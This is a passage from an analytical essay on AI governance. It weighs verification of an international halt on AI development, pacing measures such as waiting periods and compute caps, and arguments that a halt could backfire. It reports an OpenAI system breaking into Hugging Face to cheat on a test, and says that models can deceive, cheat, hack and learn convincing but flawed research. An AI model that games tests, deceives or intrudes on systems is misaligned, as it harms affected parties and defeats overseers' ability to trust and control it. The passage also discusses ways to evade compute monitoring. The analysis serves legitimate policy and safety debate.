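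Rahman recommends that states register clusters by memory as well as speed, because when training is spread across sites, each site has to hold a copy of the model. A registry of individual chips would also help, since training this way is less efficient and needs more chips in total. Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or monitoring data traffic would help much. Whistleblowers and ordinary detective work look more promising, because a large secret network needs many people to buy, install and maintain its equipment.

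Electricity use is another clue. Parshall estimates that even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. Power companies have found hidden users of that size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity flowing into its lines with customers' meter readings, traced the gaps, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

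A small cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a business that already uses much more power, so inspectors would have to visit many innocent businesses. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the visits needed are of the same order as the 30,000 or so workplace-safety inspections that US authorities carry out each year. A government that wants to find the chips can do that many. If the government is hiding them, the other members get only twenty challenge inspections a year. Grid monitoring therefore works much better against a rogue company than against a rogue state.

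Sceptics think that efforts to detect hidden training runs will eventually fail. The strongest version of this view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so nobody could control it without controlling all distributed computing. If scattered training keeps improving, large training runs may become physically undetectable within a decade. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, splitting a training run over 20 data centres might cost 30% more than using one, which a government intent on cheating could easily pay. The chip controls therefore depend on the draft's ban on research into scattered training, but researchers have already published a good deal of this work, and no ban can undo that.

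### Better algorithms

A limit on compute becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. Training a model as good as GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would then take about 10²⁴. That is not much above the ceiling, and a year later the requirement would be well below it.

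States could respond by lowering the ceiling. Miotti's treaty relies on this, with a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. But a ceiling 64 times lower would be about 1.6 × 10²² operations, which 16 unregistered H100s could reach in eleven days instead of two years. States would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters 64-fold to restore the two-year delay, from 16 H100s to a quarter of one. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would soon have to look for powerful home computers.

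The halving time could well be shorter than eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of between six and eight months. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the draft's lead author, found a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year using models from 2023 to 2025.

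If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months, and it takes ln 64 / ln r years to fall 64-fold:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | Time to fall 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption for a halt) | 20.5 months | 10.3 years |
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 6 years |
| 2.8-fold (the example above) | 8 months | 4 years |
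| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 1.1 years |

The first row shows what a research ban might achieve. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by 50% a year under their agreement, because no ban works perfectly. The ceiling would then last about ten years instead of two or four. That is a large gain, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. After twenty years of 50% improvements, the compute needed would have fallen more than 3,000-fold, so states would have to keep lowering the ceiling even with the ban in place.

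These calculations assume that progress depends only on time, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: a new kind of neural network called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute when developers use more of it. If that pattern holds, some of the measured progress came from training ever larger models, and a ceiling on training would also slow the progress that could make the ceiling less effective.

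I would not, however, count on the ceiling to do the work of the research ban.

The experiments behind this finding were small, and Epoch AI notes that applying their results at the scale of real models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. It also credits much recent progress to better training data, and observes that models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little.

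### Countries outside the agreement

Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making machines to countries that stayed out. A non-member could still rent computing power from members, who would monitor its use. Joining would give a country the right to own large clusters and to make chips, so the controls would also give countries a reason to join. The chip supply chain runs through a few companies in a few countries, so a non-member would find it slow and difficult to build its own.

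Chips already in a country that refuses to join are a bigger problem. Barnett thinks members could manage a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but that the scheme would be unworkable if holdouts had enough untracked chips. Most AI chips are in large American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast, and nobody knows how many would be too many. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, whether or not they agree to a halt.

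The agreement would also have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is partly modelled. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures. But Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their reasoning the coalition would have to prevent every such case. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it kept them, the remaining members could treat it like any other violator.

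### Force against violators

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips, or destroying a data centre by military force.

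Under the draft agreement, members could attack both members and non-members if they had credible evidence that somebody was building a superintelligence or about to start. Unauthorised work above the draft's limits would count as an attempt to build one, whatever its real purpose. The attacker would have to use no more force than necessary, explain its reasons in public and stop once the danger was over. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

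Such attacks could start a war, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe them as harmful and likely to escalate. As precedents they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to the bombing of its data centres. A country outside the agreement would also have made no promise not to retaliate. The Council would be a weak check on its own members. It would review each attack afterwards, but if it needs consensus to condemn one, the United States or China could block a verdict against itself.

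MIRI replies that the agreement makes war less likely. Even without one, governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack a rival's data centres. Inspections would let them find out that they had no need to. Stating the consequences in advance should also discourage cheating. This argument is persuasive for members that let inspectors in, but less so for a holdout that does not believe in the danger and sees the threat as an attempt to keep it weak. Barnett worries instead that leaders might never carry out the threat, though he expects that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would also be frightened enough to act against others. If so, they might also act on mistaken evidence.

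They would have little time to check it. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours and repeat GPT-5's training in about eight days. GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, but a country with more chips and better methods could go further just as quickly, while sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. They also mention a less drastic option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Without such a measure, a government that discovers a violation may have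 to choose within days between bombing a data centre and letting the training finish.

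## The case for slowing down without stopping

To enforce a halt, governments might have to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, or even bomb a rival's. Pacing requires much less. Companies would keep training stronger models but take longer over each one, and spend the extra time on safety. Amodei made the best-known case for this in two essays published in September and November 2026.

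### Why Amodei wants more time

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He has since changed his mind about slowing down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries less about the damage those agents did than about what a more capable group with the same faults could do. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

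There is some outside evidence for the speed-up. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI assistance.

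Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed, as some people assume. All of this takes time, and extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, because today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

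He gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the diseases, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

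Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that a pause may leave the world in a worse position when AI development resumes. Pacing would instead let governments speed AI up when institutions are coping and slow it down when they are not. Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the democracies slowed down alone, they might lose their lead before gaining that time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, research speed depends increasingly on compute, so the United States could give up a few months without losing its lead. This depends on keeping advanced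 chips out of China, and Amodei wants to maintain the export controls that do so.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's three steps (evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democracies, agreements with authoritarian states) need not happen in that order. The evaluators matter most for trust, since they could check whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with an employee's access could examine the training process as well as the finished model.

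Coordination among companies may need government support, because competitors who agree to limit what they develop can violate competition law. On international coordination, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

In November he outlined American legislation based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
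2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits before using a new model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match.

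The government could also block models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a model can speed up the company's AI research before any customer sees it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

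Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Embedded evaluators have started work. The company delayed pretraining (the text-prediction stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period.

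It is hard to tell how much Anthropic is giving up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors were not visibly alarmed. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outsider can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule, though the embedded evaluators perhaps could.

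### How a waiting period works

Companies have used AI in AI research for years, for example to write code that filters training data. Amodei does not object to this, but he wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people taking part or understanding what is happening. He therefore proposes that after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company must wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running out of control.

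A law would have to define when the wait begins and what the developer may do in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one version. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The wait for each checkpoint begins when the developer sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. Until the wait ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would initially be ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a specific checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

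The developer could keep training the model throughout the wait. annawang considered forbidding this, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and that better methods would accumulate in the meantime and allow a jump in capabilities afterwards.

### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of Amodei's proposals with a computer model in which better AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI. The results below are delays compared with having no rule. The first two rows come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and are medians with high uncertainty. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for which Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves.

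| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in a model. He rightly calls this assumption generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

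The gains are small because research continues during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, the company keeps using its best existing model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, the company does as much in 60 days with the old model as it would in 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays it by ten days. About thirteen such improvements make research ten times as fast, and thirteen waits add up to a delay of 130 days. To gain two years in this simplified example, the company would have to wait almost a year with every model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, floated a rule nearly that strict, under which only AI systems at least nine months old could help with AI research.

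Anthropic's six-week delay gains even less. Lifland reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The delay holds up a single training run, while researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods. Anthropic can apply what they learn in the meantime to the model it starts training in January, so that model may arrive six weeks late but be better than the one planned for November. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself, and does so again with each new model.

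All these figures depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of them. One is that compute grows by about 180% a year however fast AI advances. The other is that AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves rapidly and steadily. In ronbodkin's own version, which separates two kinds of taste, AI quickly gets better at predicting which small experiments will also work at large scale, because the results are easy to measure. It improves much more slowly at judging whether a good score reflects anything valuable.

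In the model, white-collar work is automated in February 2029 if progress on that second kind of judgement is slow, and in June 2027 if it is fast. This one doubtful assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times as far as a 90-day wait would. The model is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

### Caps on compute for AI research

Lifland and his colleagues would rather limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% for serving customers. Under the limit, capabilities would fall to 20%, serving customers would rise to 51%, and research that does not make AI more capable, such as safety research, would rise from 4% to 11%. The company would keep using its chips and could earn more from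 them, which should make the limit easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

The company would log and classify every job its chips run, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also makes AI safer. Customers' use would count too if the company trained on it.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. That is several times the delay from a 60-day wait in the group's model. A waiting period hardly matters while each new model is only a little better than the last, but a cap immediately cuts the number of experiments and AI researchers a company can run. But they think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and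 they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place, such as MIRI's draft agreement.

A company could cheat by using unreported compute or by labelling capabilities research as safety research. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Waiting periods have the same weakness. Lifland points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company can break almost any rule of this kind on chips that nobody monitors, so auditors need a full account of its compute whichever rule a government chooses.

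The group mildly prefers compute caps to deployment lags. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call caps "similarly good or slightly better". They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a deployment lag has more effect later.

What the company does with the compute it frees also matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who can take compute for safety research from customers, from capabilities research, or from both. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers alone, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

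This suggests that Larsen and Dean's example may give too much to customers and too little to safety. But Gan limits in advance how long the regulator may delay any capability, so we can't learn from the model what a long slowdown would achieve. Gan also assumes that more safety research makes AI safer, which pessimists doubt is true of present methods.

### Having AI do the alignment research

If alignment needs decades of research, an extra year makes little difference unless the research also speeds up. AI systems might do much of it, as several companies hope, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, day and night. If these systems made alignment research ten times as fast, the thirty years that Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 would shrink to three.

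The same systems also speed up work on capabilities. Amodei's waiting period would help because, for 60 to 90 days, a company could use its newest model for alignment research but not for capabilities research. A stricter version by annawang allows only safety testing, which would rule out using the new model for alignment research too. That gives up some alignment research, but the company would not have to rely on a barely tested model to design the safeguards for the next one.

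Yudkowsky and Soares object to all such plans because they think nobody could tell a correct solution from one with a hidden flaw. An AI could produce a flawed solution without intending harm. Developers reward a model for work that their graders approve of, so it may learn to produce convincing research rather than correct research.

Supporters of slowing down reply that researchers can test a method without trusting whoever invented it. Suppose an AI proposes a way to detect deception. One team trains a model to deceive in a particular way, and a second team uses the method to look for the deception without being told what it is. The result does not depend on how persuasively the AI argued for its method. Developers could also move in small steps, using models they have already checked to help check slightly stronger ones. On this view, they never need to judge a superintelligence's work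 directly.

I find this convincing for faults that researchers can reproduce in today's models. It is much weaker on the most important question, whether a method will still work on a system able to overpower the people testing it. Researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and only in models still too weak to take over. Given ronbodkin's distinction, I also worry that if AI improves fastest where results are easy to measure, it may speed up capabilities much more than alignment, because researchers can't measure whether a method would work on a superintelligence.

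Lifland calls the companies' plans for AI-run safety research "nebulous". Even with such research, he does not think the world is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

### Who should set the pace

Many critics accept that AI should slow down but do not want AI companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and that banks fear its fines.

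Evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. They would also sit beside people who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

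Amodei's November proposals answer part of this. Under them, the law would require evaluators at every frontier company, and the government would license outside testers and could block a dangerous model. Until Congress passes such a law, Karpf's description fits the current arrangement. Cooperation between companies raises a similar suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Companies that may legally agree to slow down could use the same talks to protect their profits from newcomers, so a government would at least need to supervise them.

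Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this strategy, a successful company adopts good safety practices, and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

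The proposed slowdown also falls short of Amodei's own standard. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in the AI Futures model his longer waiting period gains a few months and Anthropic's trial gains a few weeks. He calls the trial a "first small step", and the agency he proposes could lengthen the wait, so these estimates are a stronger objection to the current proposal than to waiting periods in general. But Anthropic has not adopted even the 60-day wait on its own. Häggström finds this indefensible, because he thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

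Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

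## The case that a halt would do more harm than good

Most supporters of pacing think a halt would mean giving up too much or isn't achievable. Some critics go further and expect a halt to make a catastrophe more likely, even if governments could agree to it.

The first full statement of this view came out of a debate in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The organisers of *AI Pause Debate Week* thought that March's open letter had drawn attention to slowing AI but left many questions unanswered. According to the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* (2023), everyone involved believed AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

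In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause could do harm because alignment researchers would have only weak models to study, AI would leap ahead when the pause ended, and development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. For most of the essay she assumed that only some countries would pause, because the others stood to gain too much by refusing. In a note at the top she added that she would oppose a worldwide pause too, since the institutions enforcing it might turn into a permanent tyranny. MIRI wants a halt that covers every country, so her objections that depend on some countries refusing to pause don't apply to it, but her objections about tyranny and alignment research do.

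*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives a longer list of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. So far they have not lost it. The labs ignored the open letter of 2023 and no catastrophe followed, but three years later the heads of the leading companies were themselves calling for a slower pace.

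### What has happened since 2023

No government has paused AI development, so nobody knows whether a pause would have led to the illegal laboratories, brain drain and other consequences that Belrose predicted. But she also made claims about AI itself, which can be checked against later events.

She wrote that researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well". She did not count jailbreaks against this, because people can trick a well-meaning human too. But in July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, without anyone tricking it. She also expected training to remove secret plans. She reasoned that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, acts on the whole network, and that a murder plot would not improve the model's score. Hidden cheating can improve the score, however, so training may strengthen it.

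Her second claim was that AI would by default improve gradually, letting developers use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. AI has not leapt beyond human control overnight, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that improvements are coming faster. This weakens her argument, because she wanted to protect a slow process in which people could correct mistakes. If AI takes over AI research, that process may no longer be slow, even without a pause.

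She was right that governments would find it hard to act together, and the bill Sanders and Casar presented three years later is still national. Her description of the proposals is out of date on one important point, because most proposals in 2023 did not restrict research on better chips, but the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues does.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power and methods that would let AI jump ahead once a halt ends. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued during a halt, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then train far stronger models immediately, without first learning from intermediate ones.

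Estimates of the jump depend heavily on how fast chips improve. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, and concluded that a billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing as before the pause. At Belrose's rate of improvement, the same money would buy 2.3 times as much as before the pause.

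Cheaper chips also account for only a small part of the growth in AI training compute. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold each year, it grows more than 3,000-fold over five years. At Belrose's rate, cheaper chips account for a factor of four, and larger budgets for most of the rest. To return to the old trend immediately after a five-year halt, a developer would have to spend nearly 800 times as much on one training run as it did before the halt.

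A jump that large is possible only if somebody keeps buying chips during the halt. The most likely buyers are companies that run existing models for customers. They could switch their data centres to training once the halt ended, while a developer starting from nothing would wait much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that construction delays will slow the growth of compute even without a halt, and notes that the second phase of a single cluster cost xAI nearly $10 billion in hardware.

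In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) adds that rapid progress follows only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. He doubts that they could catch up completely, because a training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the developer has already done one of 10²⁷.

Limiting chips as well as training would change most of these conditions:

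| What a large jump depends on | If governments limit only training | Under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers design faster AI chips | They continue, perhaps with less money | Members supervise or ban this research |
| Factories keep making AI chips | They continue, because customers still use existing models | They continue, but inspectors follow each chip to a registered site |
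| Researchers find better training methods | They continue | They continue more slowly, perhaps by 50% a year |
| Developers can switch quickly to large training runs | They can | They may first have to replace slow cables between the chips |
| The limit ends suddenly, or somebody evades it | Likely if the pause has a fixed end date | Possible if a member expels the inspectors or the Council lifts the limits all at once |

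Chip controls would therefore make the jump smaller but would not prevent it. If methods became 50% more efficient each year, after ten years the same compute would be about 58 times as effective. Governments could spread out the jump by raising the ceiling in steps. Belrose doubts they would manage this, because ending a pause would be a political fight and countries outside the pause would be catching up. The overhang objection applies mainly to halts that do not restrict chips or that end abruptly.

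The historical evidence suggests that such jumps are rare. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939, when war diverted industry to other uses, and 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke it. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. Jet engines had kept improving while the record stalled because hardly any of them go into racing cars. AI companies, by contrast, buy a large share of the chips they depend on, so a ban would probably slow progress in chips too. Heninger also expects investors and students to leave a field that governments have banned.

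Few technologies have gone through a ban and then a full reversal, though, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. AI is also unusual because a data centre with properly connected chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

### Whether a jump would be worse than steady progress

Belrose assumes that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates a case in which catching up quickly reduces the risk. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in the world, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far AI advances.

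In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75%, and compute doubles every six months. Suppose a company stops for twelve months at the beginning and safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. The company resumes with four times the compute. Research speed in this model grows with the square root of compute, so the company works twice as fast as before and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels.

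The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. At full speed H is 1.386, which gives a probability of 75%. Waiting adds 0.028 to H and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, which lowers the probability to about 70%. On these assumptions, a limit on research compute that slows development without stopping it, stretching the 18 months to 30, raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

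A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month also raises the risk, because the company then has a much more dangerous AI model while it waits. The figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that an advance is equally dangerous however fast a company makes it, which Belrose would reject. If hurrying makes each advance riskier, catching up could cancel the benefit of the pause. The risk model does show that an overhang is not automatically a reason against pausing.

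Growing compute can make cheating harder to stop, even if nobody ends the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between the United States and China in which both sides obey the rules but their compute keeps growing. A country that later cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. If its compute quadruples every year, a training run that would have taken a year at the start takes about 23 days two years later. The other side has less time to notice and respond, which is a reason to limit the number of chips as well as their use.

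Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that Altman gave the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move fast. He then began building far more computing hardware, which makes any later overhang larger. They also point out that racing ahead does not avoid the problem. If a company needs more compute to train a model than to run it, the end of training frees chips to run many copies, so AI could jump ahead even without a pause.

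### Studying alignment without newer models

Researchers improve alignment methods by testing them on models and revising them when something goes wrong. A halt would leave them with only the models they already had. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 as a warning, because researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked instead on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and MIRI later admitted that its own efforts had failed. She expected a pause to bring another such period, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

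This objection applies to every halt, including one that all countries obey. It is weaker today than it was in 2023 because, as Amodei argues, researchers can learn much more from current models than from those available then. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would let researchers keep studying current models during a halt.

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study it directly and use its abilities to speed up safety research. He expects the gains to shrink as they solve the easier problems. If he is right, a halt at that point would produce good research at first and less as the years went by.

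Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that stronger models would fix this. They argue that producing more AIs as early as possible does not teach anyone how to make an AI care about what its designers intend. Soares has also argued that alignment takes serial effort, in which one step has to wait for another. Extra years would help such work more than extra models or researchers, which cannot speed it up much.

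A harder problem for a halt is the overlap between alignment and capabilities research, which Belrose calls "almost inseparable". When developers began training models on human preferences between answers, for example, the models became both better behaved and much more useful. She predicted that safety researchers would need government approval, which would delay them much as drug regulators delay medical research. The draft agreement would create a body with roughly this power over research on training methods. That body could not block all work that makes AI more capable without also holding up some valuable safety research.

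### Less careful and more secretive builders

Belrose predicted that if only some countries halted AI development, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, researchers with little interest in safety would work remotely for foreign companies, and other governments would use the pause to get ahead. The average AI developer would then be less careful than before. She also expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model.

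That last prediction seems to have held up. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, and V3 was more capable than GPT-4. A pause that banned only training runs larger than GPT-4's would have allowed V3's.

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first is a strong objection to a halt in the democracies alone, but not to one that China also joins and inspectors can verify. Supporters of a pause were already making this reply in 2023. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with another participant that the pause should be based on a multilateral agreement.

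In a comment on her own essay, Belrose told people who wanted a national pause as a first step towards a global one not to assume that the global pause would follow. She asked whether a national pause would be worse than nothing if the global one never came. Campaigners for national bills still need to answer that question. A national pause could show other governments that the country adopting it is serious, but it could also let them take the lead in AI development.

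A national halt may do further harm if it exempts national security. Bostrom thinks work would move from companies to the military, with less openness, more interest in destructive uses and possibly less competent alignment research. Soldiers or politicians with exclusive access to advanced AI might also find it easier to stage a coup. An international ban that covered military projects could avoid this if its inspectors were effective. If they were not, development would continue only in secret programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate.

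Barnett thinks restraining AI is getting harder over time, and that governments may lose the ability to do it if present trends continue. He proposes building the means of enforcement early, but Belrose and Bostrom fear those means.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

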